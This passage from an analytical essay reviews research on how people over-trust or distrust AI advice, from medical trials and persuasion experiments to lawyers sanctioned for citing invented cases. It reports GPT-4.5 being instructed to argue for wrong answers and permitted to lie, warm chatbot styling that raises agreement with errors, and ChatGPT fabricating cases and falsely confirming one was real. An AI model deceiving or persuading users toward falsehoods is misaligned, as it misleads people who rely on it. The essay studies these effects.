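points in cases with wrong advice. With no cost, the gain was 15.2 points. With a cost of 5, it was 20.2. The difference between these two possibilities matters in practice because a working system would presumably be wrong in far fewer than half of cases. If it were wrong in 10%, the average effect of the cues would be

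$$0.1\times15.2\approx+1.5 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.1\times20.2-0.9\times5\approx-2.5$$

points. The same cues could thus help in the trial and do harm in a hospital.

Planted errors may also be easier for other LLMs to catch than natural ones. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. When ChatGPT makes an error on its own, the other models may have learned the same error from similar training text, and the physician would then see a green light on bad advice.

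### Physicians who should have deferred more

In the Pakistan study, the flawed-advice group received deliberately wrong recommendations in half of their cases. But when advice is usually right, deferring to it can be the better choice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer given by CORA, an LLM-based system, and the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

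Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and CORA was right. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

They would have done better still by accepting everything. Out of 736 decisions, physicians were initially right in 521, and CORA was wrong in 48 of those. They were initially wrong in 215, and CORA was right in 171 of those. CORA was therefore right in

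$$\frac{(521-48)+171}{736}=\frac{644}{736}=87.5\%$$

of decisions, about 5 points above the physicians' final accuracy. They failed to adopt a correct answer 61 times, and gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice only 17 times.

The doctors had reasons to be cautious. They couldn't know in advance how accurate CORA would be on these questions, and a doctor who treats a real patient is responsible for the decision. Exam questions also leave out much of the information a doctor can get by examining someone. Still, an analysis of only the 17 harmful changes would miss the larger of the two problems.

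The physicians' opinion of the cited sources made a large difference, as the table shows.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

In 15 of the 17 harmful changes, the physician had looked at the sources and judged that at least one supported the wrong answer. These changes hardly fit the usual definition of automation bias, because the physicians did consult other information. They may have misread it, or CORA may have found a passage that did seem to support the wrong answer. The researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so it is also possible that CORA's answer persuaded some physicians first and they then read its sources more generously.

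People can be biased towards an aid without accepting everything it produces. Chanda and colleagues consider the overall pattern different from automation bias because they would expect people with that bias to accept almost all wrong advice, which is too strict a standard.

A pathology trial found even less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings of lung tissue. In 477 of them, a pathologist who had been wrong without AI was right with it. The reverse happened in 32, and only 12 of those (0.2% of all readings) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. This is good evidence that the system helped overall, but it is weak evidence about over-reliance because the 0.2% is a share of all readings, not of those in which the AI was wrong.

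Experiments may also exaggerate how readily doctors adopt an LLM's opinion in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of their patient with notes by physicians who had not. A classification program could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion as the physician would have alone, in which case the comparison wouldn't show what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

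### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes reject good advice from machines, and there is a separate literature on this. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and offered money for accuracy. Participants chose whether their payment would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. Some had first seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out.

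People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even though they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They had also seen it make mistakes, and people lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes. This reaction leads to worse forecasts when the person's own errors would be larger than the model's.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice, and guessed again. The advice was identical for everyone, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

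$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final guess}-\text{first guess}}{\text{advice}-\text{first guess}}.$$

Someone who first guesses 160 pounds, then reads an advised estimate of 180 and settles on 170 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave advice a weight of about 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Unlike the trial in Pakistan, this experiment varied the stated source of the advice, but it didn't test whether people are more likely to accept wrong advice from a machine.

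The two sets of results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned away from the model after seeing it err, while Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no feedback on how the algorithm performed. The studies also offered different choices, and Logg and colleagues found that participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgement rather than a stranger's. Experienced forecasters in national security gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

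*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a more recent meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that trust also depends on the type of task. People tend to prefer AI to humans when they think it more capable and don't think the task requires attention to the individual. If either condition is missing, they tend to prefer humans. This would explain why someone might trust a computer to detect fraud among thousands of payments but not to diagnose her own illness, even if it is better than people at both.

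Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that roughly three-quarters of studies find algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among experts. That proportion depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose to study. If most studies cover tasks where people value a personal touch, most will find aversion, regardless of how people feel about using algorithms for calculations.

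Aversion may be one reason why giving doctors an LLM has sometimes helped so little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an early trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access may have distrusted its answers, but they may equally have asked it narrow questions and never seen the diagnosis it would have given. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources alone, but physicians working with AI didn't automatically beat the AI by itself.

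Expert scepticism helps only when the advice is wrong. It probably protected the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study from some wrong suggestions, but it made the national-security forecasters in Logg and colleagues' study less accurate. A programme that only teaches doctors to distrust AI could therefore reduce their commission errors but lead them to reject more correct diagnoses. Its designers would have to test doctors on both right and wrong advice to detect this.

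Giving people some control over an algorithm's output seems to make them less averse to using it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The limit on adjustments also kept them from making the forecasts much worse. A doctor can't adjust a diagnosis by a few per cent, so she would need another way to combine her judgement with the system's output, such as ranking several possible diagnoses before she sees the system's list.

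## Why using AI does not correct over-trust

A doctor who ranks her own diagnoses before seeing an AI system's list can see where they disagree, but she can't learn how reliable the system is unless she later finds out which was right. People who use AI every day often don't find out whether its answers were right, so long experience may do little to correct their trust. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial still believed after finishing their tasks that AI had saved them time, and the physicians in Pakistan followed flawed recommendations despite their training.

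### Errors that nobody sees

Suppose an assistant gets 2% of its answers wrong and a user checks one answer in twenty, chosen at random. In 1,000 uses she receives 20 wrong answers and finds

$$1{,}000\times0.02\times0.05=1$$

of them. Among users like her, 90% will have found no error after 100 uses, and 37% will still have found none after 1,000.

If she divides the one error she found by the 1,000 answers she received, she gets an error rate of 0.1%. She should divide by the 50 answers she checked, which gives 2%, 20 times as high. But one error in 50 checks would also fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%. Even a user who does the sum correctly can't tell from this sample whether the assistant errs once in a thousand answers or once in ten.

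A better assistant gives her even less to learn from. If it were wrong only 0.2% of the time, she would find one error in 10,000 uses. She would be safer on average but would have almost no experience of what its errors look like.

Most people check the AI answers that look odd, which works only if wrong answers look odd. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people detect AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that wrong answers can be as fluent, confident and coherent as right ones. Some errors become obvious, such as code that won't run. But a reader may never discover that a summary of a report is wrong, and someone who follows bad career advice and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was to blame.

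In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33). Trusting people may simply choose to use chatbots more, so the correlation doesn't prove that use creates trust, but it gives no sign that use reduces trust. Participants also didn't detectably change how often they agreed with the chatbot over the six questions, although it was wrong on half of them. The researchers didn't tell them along the way which answers were right.

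### Experiments with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested whether people need such feedback. They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

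Participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and could change their answer after each conversation. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make false statements. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the advisor argued against whatever the participant had originally answered. The table shows how many people it persuaded in that conversation.

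| Experiment | Participants learned the right answers as they went | Won over by an assistant with a helpful record | Won over by an assistant with an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third (420 students) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied much less on an assistant that had kept misleading them. Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it. In the last row, the unhelpful assistant did better than the helpful one, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

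The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the last conversation was about a question participants had answered correctly, with about 95% confidence, whereas in the first two experiments they had been unsure of their answer. Every assistant in the third experiment's last conversation, including the "helpful" ones, was therefore arguing for a wrong answer. The 67% is the share of people whom an assistant with a good record talked out of a correct belief.

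About half of the participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message giving the assistant's answer, instead of having a conversation with it. Fewer of them switched to that answer than in the conversation group, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% switched if the earlier messages had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can apparently learn that a source is unreliable without a conversation, but only if they find out when it was wrong.

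### What the participants could have known

Participants acted sensibly when they followed the helpful assistant to a wrong answer. Those who received feedback had seen it answer all four earlier questions correctly. They had also learned that two of their own four answers were wrong, although they had been very confident in those too. On that evidence, the assistant was a better guide than their own confidence. Participants could not have foreseen that Jones and colleagues had arranged for it to fail on the fifth question.

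The 61% who followed the unhelpful assistant in the first experiment are harder to defend. They had just seen it argue for four wrong answers in a row, and people in that group rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. With two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can choose the opposite. But they had very little confidence in their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance.

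The participants without feedback had less evidence for judging the assistant than most users do. The assistant agreed with two of their first four answers whether it was helpful or unhelpful, and half of their own answers were wrong, so they could not infer its reliability from how often it agreed with them. Outside the laboratory, someone who asks about her own field is usually right when she is confident, so an assistant that keeps contradicting her has probably made mistakes. Because the experiments removed this clue, they may exaggerate how badly people judge an assistant without feedback.

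Even so, participants did notice some of the assistant's errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when people who received no feedback disagreed with the assistant, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had been hearing wrong answers trusted it no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

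The experiments have other limits. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations each, and the researchers measured their answers immediately afterwards. Ordinary assistants are not wrong every time, and they are not instructed to defend their errors. When a user challenges a genuine error, a chatbot may concede. Jones and colleagues' assistants conceded in only 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer, and when they did, they rarely persuaded someone who had disagreed.

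### LLM advisers and human ones

The fourth experiment had 386 American participants, recruited online. Some acted as advisers, while others received advice from them or from GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human adviser.

This may mostly reflect better arguments from the LLM, although Jones and colleagues describe it as greater trust in LLMs. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the subject, and they had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the LLM's. Even when they argued for a right answer, 35% of them said something false to support it, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The result doesn't show that people would believe an LLM over a doctor.

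When participants disagreed with the LLM in the first conversation, before it had a track record, it persuaded them 83% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in LLMs and lose it when they see errors. But the LLM was more often right in the first conversations than in the last, and right answers are easier to defend. In a comparison that allowed for this, a record of being helpful raised its success rate from 74% to 90%. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the increase was less certain when they calculated it another way. If the increase is real, good experience also builds trust, and makes people more likely to be misled when a usually reliable assistant is wrong.

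### How the answer is presented

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer partly by how it looks. Good presentation would lead them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but many forms of presentation lead them to accept more answers whether they are right or wrong.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people problems they were unlikely to be able to solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from an LLM, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation. The acceptance rates in the table follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

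| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| The text the model generated while working on the problem | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that text | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In their results, though, a one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5. Arguments for and against best helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 6. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but by less. With about 100 judgements behind each percentage, differences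 of up to seven points could easily be chance.

Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated how often an LLM was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the LLM's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

**Source links** seem to help more. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, presumably because links make checking easier. But people have to open the links, and in Yazan and colleagues' study, the chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of visits to ordinary web pages, even though it always gave them. Participants who checked answers mostly used a search engine. A source can also mislead, as when dermatologists thought a cited passage supported a wrong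 answer.

**Warmth** can affect whether people agree with a chatbot, even though it gives them no information about accuracy. Yazan and colleagues gave about half of their participants a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with a friendly offer of more help. Its answers contained the same facts as the neutral version's. With other factors held constant, the warm chatbot about doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%. The estimate for right answers was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth therefore probably makes people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong. The study found no effect on people's overall accuracy or on whether they checked the answers.

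AI systems can reduce over-reliance by expressing uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions. When the LLM expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

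Expressing doubt is most useful when it marks the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the assistant expresses doubt about 20, including 8 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 20 can find most of the errors. If the assistant expresses the same doubt about all 100, she can't tell which to check first. This is probably why general warnings have so little effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study where the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnoses. In another study they cite, telling people where a system tends to fail worked better because it gave them something to look for.

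### Errors that remain after the assistant is gone

Someone who stops using a faulty assistant may keep making its mistakes. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had people classify pictures of tissue samples to diagnose an invented disease. The diagnosis depended on which of two cell colours was more common. Some participants received recommendations from a supposed AI system that was consistently wrong about one kind of picture.

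Participants with the AI made more errors on those pictures than participants without it. They then classified further pictures alone and still made the same errors as the AI. They no longer had a recommendation to defer to, so they had apparently learned the wrong rule from the AI.

In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2025), Glickman and Sharot found that people's own judgements can drift while they are using a biased AI. They asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. People answered before seeing the AI's answer each time, but their first answers gradually moved towards its bias. The AI was present throughout, so the experiment does not replicate Vicente and Matute's main result.

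It is usually sensible to learn from a source that seems to know more, and Vicente and Matute's participants had no reason to expect a consistent error. The task was also simple and artificial, and its second part came soon after the first. A radiologist might unlearn such a mistake after seeing biopsy results, but people who never find out whether they were right might keep making it for years.

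Inherited errors also make it harder to notice when the assistant is wrong. Suppose a clinic replaces its faulty system and asks the staff who used it to judge the new one. If they have learned to misread one kind of scan, they may mark the new system's correct readings of those scans as errors. The clinic would do better to compare the staff's readings and the new system's readings with biopsy results.

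### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

If experience corrects over-trust anywhere, it should do so among lawyers, because they get unusually clear feedback. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a court case exists, and judges publicly punish lawyers for citing invented ones.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that it had made up. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the passenger's lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin,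 a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, notes that Castel punished them largely for continuing to defend the citations after others questioned them.

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, told the court that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could invent cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. His explanation is plausible for early 2023, when he would have had little reason to know better. His research subscription was also limited.

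The case received so much publicity that the programmer Simon Willison expected it to deter other lawyers. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

Later lawyers have given other explanations. Koebler and Roscoe collected some for the news site 404 Media in *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025), where lawyers blamed things such as illness, family emergencies, assistants and computer problems. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), one lawyer used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its citations into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked them. The official who read the brief wrote that the authorities it cited had persuaded him, or nearly had, until he looked for them and found that two didn't exist. All these explanations come from people trying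 to avoid or reduce a penalty, so they are weak evidence of what those people believed.

A direct warning doesn't always work either. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. In June 2025 the defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation. The court warned him again, and he submitted another brief with one more invented case. In February 2026 the judge decided the case against his client by default, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

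That lawyer had AI review his brief three times but never checked the citations himself. If each review had independently caught 80% of the invented cases, only 0.8% would have survived, so the draft would have had to contain 1,750 of them for 14 to remain. The reviews must have missed most of the errors or kept missing the same ones. He responded to the risk of error by using more AI, when he needed an independent source.

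The arithmetic of a brief makes checking worthwhile even with a fairly reliable tool. If each citation has a 2% chance of being invented, a brief with 20 of them has a

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx33\%$$

chance of containing at least one. Looking up 20 cases might take an hour or two. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools for doing this, which her employer, the non-profit Free Law Project, builds.

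### Research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Some lawyers try to avoid the problem by paying for AI tools that search a database of real cases before they answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations in its tool, and Thomson Reuters claimed that its own tool's approach avoided hallucinations.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested AI legal research tools from two companies on just over 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated 43% of the time, so lawyers were right to trust the specialist tools more than GPT-4, but not as much as the advertising suggested.

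The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. A tool could therefore fail their test even if every link led to a real case, as promised. A lawyer who clicks the link and sees that the case exists may stop there, although she needs to read the case to know whether it supports her argument.

These rates shouldn't be taken as the error rate in everyday legal work, because the researchers included difficult questions, such as ones with a false premise. They also tested the tools in 2024, so the rates may be out of date.

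### What the number of cases can show

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. It held 149 cases in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 that November.

The total number of cases can only rise, so the number of new cases is more informative, and it seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Legal Reader's earlier article, *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, described the problem as accelerating because the United States had more cases in the first half of 2026 (574) than in all of 2025 (526). Both reports may have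 been accurate when they appeared.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. If Robert's quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 1,406 of the 2,334 cases date from before April 2026. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 cases in mid-May, which leaves 49 for the second quarter up to then. If that quarter's 435 cases were spread evenly, about 225 would have been decided by mid-May, so the page was probably missing around 175 cases then. The latest quarters may be just as incomplete now.

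The database also includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. According to Legal Reader, 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves. Many of them may never have heard of *Mata v. Avianca*, so their mistakes are weak evidence of whether publicity taught lawyers anything. Other trackers count differently; *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), for example, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

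Even a perfect count of court decisions wouldn't measure trust. The number of cases depends on four things multiplied together:

- how many filings people write with AI;
- how often the AI puts an invented citation in the draft;
- how often the writer leaves it in;
- how often a court notices and Charlotin finds the decision.

Only the third reflects over-trust. If use doubles and the share of errors that reach the database rises from 20% to 30%, the number of recorded cases triples even though writers are as careful as before. Use has certainly grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer of 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know to look for invented cases.

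A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If use grew by a fifth over that period, cases per use fell by about a third. Charlotin told Robert that he mainly credits better models and tools. Suppose these halved the number of invented citations per draft, and courts were as likely to notice them as before. If writers had kept leaving in the same share of invented citations, cases per use would have fallen by half. A fall of only a third would mean that this share rose by about 36%, so over-trust grew while the count fell.

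Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. Most lawyers who use AI may have learned to check its output, or they may have been lucky, and the database doesn't show which. Researchers could find out by giving lawyers AI-written drafts with a few invented citations and recording how many they remove. Repeating this every year with new lawyers and equally convincing errors would show whether the profession was becoming more careful.
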